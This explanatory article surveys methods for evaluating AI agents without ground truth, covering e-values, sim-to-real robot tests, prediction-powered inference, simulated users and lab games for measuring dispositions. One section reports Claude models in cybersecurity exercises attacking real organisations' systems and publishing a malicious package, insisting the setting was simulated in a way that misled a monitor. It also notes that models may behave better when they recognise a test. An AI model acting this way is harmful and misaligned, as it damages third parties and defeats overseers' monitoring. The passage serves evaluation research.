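Sometimes an evaluator can test each decision separately, even though nobody knows the best one. If an agent changes an online shop, for example, the evaluator can show the old and new versions to different customers. The results are noisy, so the evaluator never learns for certain whether the change helped. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) shows how to score an agent from such evidence.

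Their method uses *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers calculated from data. An e-value averages at most 1 if a particular hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a $1 bet against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. A large payout is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

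Suppose the hypothesis is that a change to the shop did not help, so on any day the new version has at most an even chance of outselling the old one. The e-value starts at 1. Each day, the evaluator multiplies it by 1.5 if the new version sells more and by 0.5 if it sells less. With even chances, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the new version wins on 8 of 10 days, the e-value is 1.5⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 6.4. If it wins on 5, the e-value is about 0.24. The evaluator can stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient, because under the hypothesis the expected e-value is at most 1 however they decide when to stop.

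Now suppose an agent makes ten changes, eight with an e-value of 6.4 and two with an e-value of 0.24. A simple form of the method counts each change as 2 − *e* failures, or as zero if *e* is above 2. The first eight changes count as zero and the other two as 1.76 each, for a total of about 3.5. The estimated lower bound is therefore 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 helpful changes.

This works because the e-value of an unhelpful change averages at most 1, so 2 − *e* averages at least 1, and the change adds at least one failure to the estimate on average. A helpful change never adds less than zero, so the estimated number of failures is, on average, at least the true number. Evidence against the hypothesis that a change helped gives an upper bound on the number of helpful changes in the same way.

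The guarantee holds on average over many runs, so the lower bound may be too high in any one run. Cho and colleagues also construct confidence sets, which contain the true number in at least a chosen share of runs, such as 90%. Both guarantees hold even when the agent chooses each change after seeing earlier results.

That condition is hard to satisfy, because agents react to noise. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent makes a good change, but its test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. After a false alarm, the agent adds a harmful "fix". A method that weights the evidence differently for each possible combination of good and bad changes fails 14.5% of the time, although it is supposed to fail at most 10%. Using the same weights for every combination reduces the failure rate to 4.5%.

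In a case study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Cho and colleagues timed each change on new test networks until the evidence was strong or they had made 150 comparisons. They then bounded the share of each model's changes that gave a speed-up of at least 5%. The lower bound for Opus was about 15%, and the upper bound for Haiku was 11%, which suggests that Opus made useful changes more often. However, these bounds hold only on average, so the gap between them is not a significance test. Cho and colleagues present the study as a demonstration rather than a full comparison.

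The score also measures only whether changes help, so it doesn't show whether better ones were available. An agent that makes ten tiny but reliable improvements gets a perfect score, while one that doubles a program's speed on one attempt and fails on the other nine gets 10%. An evaluator can partly correct for this by requiring a larger improvement or giving important decisions more weight.

In a persistent world, it is also hard to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic could not run the same office shop both with and without a discount, the way one can run two versions of a program at once. In a simulation, an evaluator could copy the world just before a decision, make a different choice in each copy, and play on from each many times. The comparison would still depend on who makes the later decisions, since an investment in young players is worth little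 if the next manager sells them.

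## Simulators checked against reality: robots and simulated users

Nobody has run the same set of agents in both Vending-Bench and a real shop like the one in Project Vend. Robotics researchers do run such paired tests, putting the same control program into a simulated robot and a real one and counting how often each succeeds.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation programs this way. They scanned a room full of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in 2019. Each program drove the same routes 45 times in the simulator and 45 times on a real wheeled robot. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took under a minute.

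The researchers' *sim-versus-real correlation coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between the programs' simulated and real scores. Under the competition's settings, it was only 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the programs almost always reached the goal in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of programs changed order between simulation and reality.

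Much of the problem came from the simulator letting the robot slide along walls it hit, which the programs had learned to use to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when it touches a wall. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, but five pairs were still in the wrong order.

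The tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine programs and the same room. The best setting also had no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as told. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a new one that exploits a different flaw. Similarly, KataGo's defences stopped the known attacks but not newly trained ones.

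### Order and level

A simulator can rank agents correctly while getting their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), three robot policies (control programs) ranked the same in simulation as on the robot in both tasks, but simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. The simulator could help a researcher choose between these policies, but not decide whether one is reliable enough to use. With only three policies, a random guess at their order would also be right one time in six.

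Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, explicitly aimed to preserve order rather than level. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for two common types of robot arm, and proposed a measure of ranking error called *mean maximum rank violation*:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is zero if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the right order, and otherwise the difference between their real success rates. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time in reality. If the simulator swaps the top two, each has a violation of 5 points, and the MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3 ≈ 3.3 points, or 0.033. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is (0 + 45 + 45)/3 = 30 points, or 0.30. An ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much.

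With six policies on three tasks, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.924 with real results and an MMRV of 0.056. Predicting the policies' order from their error on recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, was also much more sensitive than another to the colour of the robot's arm. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by wrapping a real arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

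More realism did not always help. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, a photographic background with the original drawer and arm gave an MMRV of 0.087. Making the drawer realistic as well worsened it to 0.142, and making the arm realistic too improved it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that mismatched parts in a partly realistic scene disrupt the policies. Refining only part of a poker abstraction could also make the resulting strategy worse, though for a different reason.

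Many newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what the robot's camera would see. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares one with a public leaderboard of real trials. *PrimeSim* (2026) tests two against a conventional simulator, so its results do not show how well either matches reality.

| Simulator | Policies | Correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 6 | 0.924 | MMRV 0.056 |
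| *DREAM*, two tasks | 3 | 0.98 and 0.99 | MMRV 0 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.989 | Rank correlation 0.970 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | 0.99 | Rank correlation 1.00 |
| Comparison model in *PrimeSim* | 8 | 0.91 | Rank correlation 0.90 |

A model whose predictions correlate highly with real results can still misrank the best policies. The three strongest policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, but the last model in the table underestimated these rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. It therefore predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, which put the best policy narrowly last of the three. A developer using it to pick the best policy would have picked the wrong one.

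A single very weak policy can also produce a high correlation. Suppose four policies succeed 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% of the time, and a simulator reverses their order by giving 66%, 64%, 62% and 60%. Adding a fifth policy that scores 5% in both raises the correlation from −1 to 0.985. Among seven real policies, *AnyRank* (2026) found a high correlation with one outlier included, but the simulated results were little help in ranking the rest. An outlier is unlikely to explain *RoboWorld*'s result, because its rank correlation of 0.970 is about what swapping two adjacent policies would give.

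The simulation also has to match the particular real setting. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general simulated benchmark and results on real robots, and 0.895 for a simulation built to mirror the real experiments. Even a matched simulation can be wrong about one scene. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the two policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time in reality but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. The real difference may be due to chance, but the 36-point gap in simulation would have looked decisive.

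Some simulators now also give success rates close to the real ones. The one in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) missed the policies' real success rates by an average of 2.41 points. Measuring that error requires real trials, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that most results for agents that control robots by writing code include none.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

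Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. The evaluator then tests it on 50 scenes both in the simulator and in reality, and it succeeds in 72% of the simulated scenes and 60% of the real ones. The simulated success rate was 12 points too high on these scenes, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any large set of cheap predictions and small set of trusted measurements. With $N$ simulated runs and $n$ paired ones, the estimate is

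$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)-Y_i\right)$$

where $f$ is the simulated result for a scene and $Y$ the real one. The scenes $\tilde X_i$ are simulated only, while the scenes $X_i$ are also run in reality. The second term, called the *rectifier*, is the simulator's average error. Another way to get 58% is to start from the robot's 60% and subtract 2 points, because the 50 paired scenes were slightly easier than average for the simulator (72% against 70%).

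How much the simulator helps depends on how often it agrees with reality scene by scene. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the simulator's errors and of its results. With the 50 real trials alone, the margin in the example is 13.6 points. If the simulator and the robot disagree on 10 of the 50 scenes, the corrected estimate has a margin of 12.3 points, which would otherwise take about 61 real trials. If they disagree on 22, about as many as they would if the two sets of results were unrelated, the margin grows to 18.3 points, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the simulator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by choosing a weight for the predictions from the data, so that poor predictions count for little.

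In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two robot policies. It reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. They also give an example where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help.

The basic method assumes that the paired scenes and the simulated ones are independent draws from the same population, and that nobody used the paired results to build the simulator. So a team that tunes its simulator until it matches the 50 real trials needs new real trials to correct the simulator's results. Each policy also needs its own real trials, because a simulator may overrate one policy and underrate another.

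These assumptions make the method hard to use with solved games. An evaluator could have a chess engine grade 1,000 endgame positions, check a random 50 of them against exact tables and correct the engine's average. This would work for endgames of that kind but not for whole games, because positions with seven pieces are not a random sample of all chess positions. The method relies on random sampling, instead of a separate claim of similarity, to ensure that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones on average. It therefore can't be used when nobody can find the right answer for any of the cases of interest.

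### Simulated customers

Evaluators of language-model agents often simulate people instead of physics. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests to an online shop, such as returning an order, while another language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the necessary information.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o) and changed only the simulated customer. On 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain that would look like a better agent on a leaderboard.

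The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it completed in all five. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with Americans.

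That difference of 5 points is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the Americans. The average absolute gap across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

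Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time at a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks probably landed in the hardest group by chance. Those tasks would have looked easier in a second test, even with the same simulated customer. Repeating the simulated runs on the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

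This problem matters less for comparing groups of people, because every group drew on the same tasks. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

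The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between speakers of the two American dialects when all ages were included. The gap was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. A simulated customer gives one score for everybody, so it cannot show that the agent serves some customers worse.

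Simulated customers also behaved differently from real ones. They used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or left part of it undone. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore put too little effort into helping confused customers.

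*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar differences in a larger comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. The ones the researchers tested as judges also often rated the agent more favourably than people did. Such cooperative users would be a poor test of the weakness in Project Vend, where employees talked the shopkeeper into discounts.

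Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent, so they could compare its success rates with simulated and real customers, but not check whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. If every agent's success rate is 5 points lower with real customers, the ranking will be the same. But an agent that is good at asking clarifying questions might rank several places higher with real customers. To check this, researchers would have to test several agents with both simulated and real customers, much as Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation programs in both simulation and reality.

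### The case for ranking by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards should reward scores that hold up on new tasks. The paper focuses on agents for industrial maintenance and cites a competition with 149 teams that had a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track.

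These figures are weaker evidence than Patel and colleagues suggest in the paper's introduction, where they conclude that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment. The planning ranking carried over fairly well, even though average scores fell by 11.3 points. The execution figure has a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues later call it only suggestive.

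They propose three tests of whether a ranking carries over:

- Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and check the order on the rest.
- Rank them on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and check the order on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Reword the tasks, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, and check whether the results change.

Shadarevian and colleagues had already run something like the first two tests when they compared their card-game ranking with results in new card games and in other kinds of games.

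Patel and colleagues also state in advance what would count against their position. For example, they say their concern would be moot if the original and new rankings had a correlation of 0.85 or more in at least two of the three tests. This commitment is useful, but a correlation below 0.85 would not by itself support them, because luck can reorder agents of similar ability even when the two sets of tasks are equivalent. A fairer comparison would be the correlation between the agents' rankings on two random halves of the original tasks.

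The correlation describes a whole ranking, so it cannot say which agent is best. To rank individual agents, Patel and colleagues suggest a score that starts from the agent's average and subtracts penalties for inconsistency:

$$PV = \alpha\,\bar Y - \beta\,\sigma - \gamma\,\text{IQR}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average score on the original tasks, $\sigma$ is how much the agent's rank varies between the three tests, and IQR is the range of the middle half of its task scores. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are still to be chosen.

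The last term could make a worse agent outscore a better one if tasks are scored only as pass or fail. An agent that passes half of them has an IQR of 1, while one that passes 10% has an IQR of 0, because the middle half of its scores are all failures. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and the agents' ranks are equally stable, the better agent would score 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 before the rank penalty, and the worse one would score 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Patel and colleagues plan to fit the weights to data, which might remove this problem, but they have not yet run the study.

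All three tests also take place within the benchmark. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking the rankings to outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. An agent could keep its rank across all three tests and still perform badly in a factory.

### When the agent may think the situation is unreal

Engineers can improve a robot simulator by fixing its physics. Simulations for language models have a further problem, because a model may act differently if it classifies a situation as not real.

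Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in cybersecurity exercises where Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and real systems installed it.

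Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, but later concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When other copies of the model saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise it as real. The model's stated belief also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not.

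To find out what drove the models' behaviour, Anthropic replayed the transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence. When Claude Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with added evidence that the business was real. Denying permission had a much larger effect. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited it.

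Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise to test newer models. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real situations. It also has reservations about how precisely the tests rank the models, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

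A simulated test could rank two models in the wrong order, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A acts harmfully in 60% of the situations it takes to be simulated and 2% of those it takes to be real, while model B does so in 10% of both. If model A recognises half of the test runs as simulated, its harmful rate in the test is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 2 = 31%, about three times model B's. In deployment, where it mistakes only 5% of situations for simulations, its rate is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.9%, about half of model B's. A test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

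Prediction-powered inference could correct such errors only if simulated outcomes were paired with real ones, and nobody can responsibly collect such pairs by letting models attack real systems. Accidents provide a few real outcomes. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, from evaluations, training and other sources, for signs of internet access and found no case of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. Four incidents are far too few to correct a simulated rate, and they are not a random sample of the situations that arise when models are used.

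## From lotteries and laboratory games to behaviour in open situations

A poker score measures a skill, and winning more chips is always better. Evaluators also want to measure *dispositions*, which are tendencies such as caution, generosity and willingness to cooperate. Economists use very small games to measure these in people. In the *dictator game*, one player gets £10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. A gift of £3 is an exact score, but no solver can determine whether it is the right amount, and it may not show how generous the giver is elsewhere.

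### Do laboratory games predict how people behave?

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argued that such games may be a poor guide to conduct outside the laboratory. In their model, a person values an action $a$ both morally ($M$) and for its effect on their wealth ($W$):

$$U(a,v,n,s) = M(a,v,n,s) + W(a,v)$$

Here $v$ is the size of the stakes, $n$ is the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ is how closely other people are watching. Participants know an experimenter is recording their choices, so $s$ is unusually high, and the model predicts that they will give up more money to do the right thing than they would in private. Levitt and List add that volunteers may differ from other people, and that the stakes and context of a game rarely match those of real decisions.

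Some of their evidence comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them, they did this only when buyers could check a card's quality and might come back.

*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarises a 2011 reply by the economist Colin Camerer. He argued that most experiments test general theories, so they need not resemble any particular outside setting. He also argued that most of the features Levitt and List criticise are not essential to laboratory work, since experimenters can raise the stakes or recruit professionals. When researchers have matched a laboratory task closely to a field setting, he added, the results have usually agreed. Levitt and List accept that a test of a theory may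 not need to generalise, but an evaluator who wants to use a game to predict conduct needs results that do.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, which a journal published in 2019, tested such predictions on 363 people, mostly current and former students in London. The participants played seven games:

- two dictator games;
- two *ultimatum games*, in which the second player can reject the split and leave both with nothing;
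- two *trust games*, in which the first player sends money that triples on the way, and the second decides how much to return;
- a *public goods game*, in which four players contribute to a fund that doubles and is then split equally.

On another day, each participant left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met a research assistant who made one of five requests. Of the people who received each request, 88% agreed to help carry boxes, 70% lent a phone, 58% gave money to a children's charity, 50% gave to the laboratory's research fund and 33% gave to an environmental charity.

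The games predicted almost none of the field behaviour. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of the 40 correlations between a game and a field behaviour was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. Combining several games helped little. In 11 of 18 regressions, the games together explained less than 7% of the variation in field behaviour. Most of the decisions in the games did correlate with each other, so agreement between similar tests did not mean that they predicted behaviour in the field.

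With 44 to 73 people in each situation, the study could easily have missed weak correlations. If a game's true correlation with a field behaviour were 0.2, a sample of 50 would detect it only about 28% of the time. The researchers also pooled the three kinds of donation, which gave them 180 people and, for the games that everyone played, raised the chance of detecting such a correlation to about 77%. They still found none. The games may have some predictive power, but a strong relation with donations is unlikely.

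Other studies have had mixed results. For example, Karlan found in 2005 that people who returned more money in a trust game were more likely to repay loans. In a meta-analysis of published and unpublished correlations, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found that 39.7% were significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

It is also unclear which behaviours the games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals. Thirty-four of them linked the games to life outside the laboratory, and together those 34 named 46 different settings, from tipping to military action. A game's defenders can therefore explain a successful prediction by finding an analogy, and dismiss a failed one by saying the game was never meant to predict that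 behaviour.

### Making the game more like the situation

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested whether a game predicts behaviour better when it resembles that behaviour. They ran four versions of the dictator game, with about 100 people in each main experiment. A few days later, the participants walked past someone collecting for a charity on campus.

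| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Share €5 with another student | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then share it with a charity | 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a charity collector at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came when participants had to earn the money. People who gave nothing on campus had given an average of €1.96 to charity in the second version, where the experimenter gave them the money. The results support Camerer's argument that closely matched tasks can generalise.

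However, the better games did not predict whether the same people later looked at volunteering opportunities sent by email. The last version is so close to the campus encounter that it may mainly measure how people respond to a charity collector, rather than their general generosity. Such a measure is useful if the evaluator knows in advance which situation matters, but an open-ended environment can produce situations nobody planned for.

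### Surveys, lotteries and advice from language models

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked a similar question about caution. They tested 54 language models from six companies and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough for the scores to mean something. They also tested 547 people. The tests were of three types:

- *Surveys* ask how likely someone is to do risky things, such as taking a skydiving class. The main survey has 30 questions.
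- *Lotteries* offer choices such as a 50% chance of $20 or a certain $8. The small lotteries had a prize of $10, and the large ones had prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.
- *Dilemmas* are people's own accounts of risky decisions, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The person or model either writes advice or chooses between two replies, a bolder one by Grok 4.20 and a more cautious one by GPT-5.6 Terra.

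The table shows how well the main survey and the small lotteries predicted preferences between the two replies. The preference scale runs from −2 to 2, and a higher score means a stronger preference for the bolder reply.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 254 | 29 |
| Change in preference per survey point | 0.168 | 0.527 |
| Variation explained by the survey | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| Variation explained by the lotteries | 0.1% | 4.7% |

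Both survey slopes are statistically significant, but neither lottery result is. The survey also predicted how risky the models' written advice was, but not how risky people's was. Fish and colleagues conclude that models generalise in a human-like way and that surveys have "amplified" predictive power for models.

The evidence for amplification is borderline. The difference between the slopes, 0.36 with a standard error of about 0.19, just misses the usual threshold for significance. The gap in explained variation is partly due to the study design. Each person judged replies to only two dilemmas, while each model judged replies to hundreds, so chance affected the people's scores much more.

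The published scores can also be used to calculate how the tests correlate across the 29 models. People wrote the 508 "participants' dilemmas" for the study, and the 26 "chat dilemmas" come from public logs of chatbot conversations.

| Tests compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Main survey and second survey | 0.80 |
| Written advice on the two sets of dilemmas | 0.79 |
| Preferred advice on the two sets of dilemmas | 0.77 |
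| Small and large lotteries | 0.17 |
| Main survey and preferred advice, participants' dilemmas | 0.53 |
| Main survey and written advice, participants' dilemmas | 0.39 |
| Main survey and preferred advice, chat dilemmas | 0.20 |
| Main survey and written advice, chat dilemmas | 0.14 |
| Main survey and large lotteries | 0.03 |
| Large lotteries and preferred advice, participants' dilemmas | −0.21 |
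| Large lotteries and written advice, participants' dilemmas | −0.20 |

With 29 models, a correlation below about 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore predicts advice on the study's dilemmas, but there is no clear evidence that it predicts advice on those taken from real chatbot conversations.

Part of the relation reflects which company made each model. Claude models tend to have high survey scores and a relatively strong preference for the bolder replies, while most OpenAI models score lower on both. When models are compared only with others from the same company, the correlation between survey scores and preferred advice falls from 0.53 to 0.09, while the correlation between survey scores and written advice falls only from 0.39 to 0.34. A developer choosing between two models from one company would therefore learn little from the survey about which advice they prefer,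 but perhaps something about the advice they write.

The practical effect on written advice is small. Fish and colleagues estimate that one extra survey point makes a model 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The most and least cautious models are 1.28 points apart on the survey, which corresponds to a difference of about 6.5 percentage points in how likely they are to recommend that option.

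Fish and colleagues say the small lotteries failed because models often treat them as mathematics problems. A 50% chance of $10 is worth $5 on average, so a model takes any certain payment above $5 and refuses any below it. Fourteen of the 29 models got exactly the score this rule produces, so the test reveals little about how the models differ.

Larger prizes did separate the models, but the results still did not predict the advice, so the explanation is incomplete. Claude Opus 5 had the fourth-highest willingness to take risks on the survey and one of the lowest in the large lotteries. It recommended a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, although the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude models may be open to new experiences but careful with money. However, answers to the survey's financial questions alone differed from the lottery results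 in much the same way, which counts against their explanation.

### Cooperation in small and large groups

The same disposition can lead to different results in different groups, even if every member keeps the same strategy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs could play in groups of up to 256 without further calls to the models.

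The programs played 20 rounds of three games. One was a public goods game like the one above. In the *collective risk* game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the *common resource* game, players harvest a shared stock that shrinks if too many of them take too much.

Results in small groups were sometimes a poor guide to large ones. In the common resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, and an evaluator who tested only that size would have chosen Gemini. But in groups of 64, group earnings were only halfway between the lowest and highest possible, even when all of Gemini's programs were collective. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every size.

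Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, then tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the group's earnings at the end, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups. The users were switching between fixed sets of strategies, so this does not mean that the models became less cooperative. The incentives also changed with group size. In the public goods game, each contribution doubles and the group shares it equally. A player who contributes 1 gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64, so the player's net loss almost doubles, from 0.5 to about 0.97.

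All three games are simple, with two possible actions and no communication, and Willis and colleagues leave richer environments to later work. Neither their study nor the one on risk compares a model's cooperation in a small game with its cooperation in a richer world. Researchers could make that comparison by running the same models in a public goods game and in a persistent world where they share resources, then checking whether the models that contribute more in the game also share more in the world.

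### Why a disposition may carry over worse than a skill

The ranking that Shadarevian and colleagues obtained from card games had a correlation of 0.95 with models' average strength in six other games. Comparing this with the average correlation of 0.14 for people's social behaviour exaggerates the difference between skills and dispositions. The models ranged from very weak to near-perfect at cards, while students at one university may not differ much in generosity. The card-game figures are also averages over many matches, while Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez observed only one act per person in the field.

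There are still good reasons to expect dispositions to carry over less well. A player trying to win at cards can use much the same ability whatever the game is called, but which choice is generous or cautious depends on what kind of situation the player thinks it is. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma changed greatly depending on whether it was called the "Community" or the "Wall Street" game. Wording can affect models just as strongly. GPT-4o-mini bluffed far more when the same rules were described formally. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time with a collective prompt and 8% with a selfish one. Those prompts were explicit instructions, so the results show how easily a user can change a model's behaviour, not how it behaves by default.

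Imaginary stakes also matter more for dispositions than for skill. A model can play poker well for worthless chips, but it gives up nothing by being generous with imaginary money. Among people, the size of real stakes can matter. In one dictator game experiment that Levitt and List describe, the median gift fell from 40% to 20% of the money when the amount to be divided rose from $10 to $100. Fish and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a test of a language model is more like a hypothetical question or a real choice, since the model does not need money in either case.

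Players can supply their own context when a game is presented without one. When researchers ran a public goods game among the Orma, a people in Kenya, the players likened it to *harambee*, a local custom of contributing to projects such as schools and roads, and gave generously. Other communities heard almost the same description of the game and behaved very differently. The Orma's contributions were evidence of how they treat *harambee*, but not necessarily of how they would treat a stranger asking for money.

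### Averaging over many situations

A common reply is that one small game is simply too short a test. Psychologists don't judge anxiety from one question, and the average of many varied games might reveal a stable tendency that each of them measures badly. If any two situations have a correlation of $r$, the correlation between a person's average over $k$ situations and their average over $k$ others is

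$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.14$, the figure rises to 0.62 for averages of 10 situations and 0.80 for averages of 25. Single acts can therefore be weakly related even when the overall tendency is fairly stable. But even an average over unlimited games would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.14} \approx 0.37$ with any single act, because much of what determines that act is specific to the situation.

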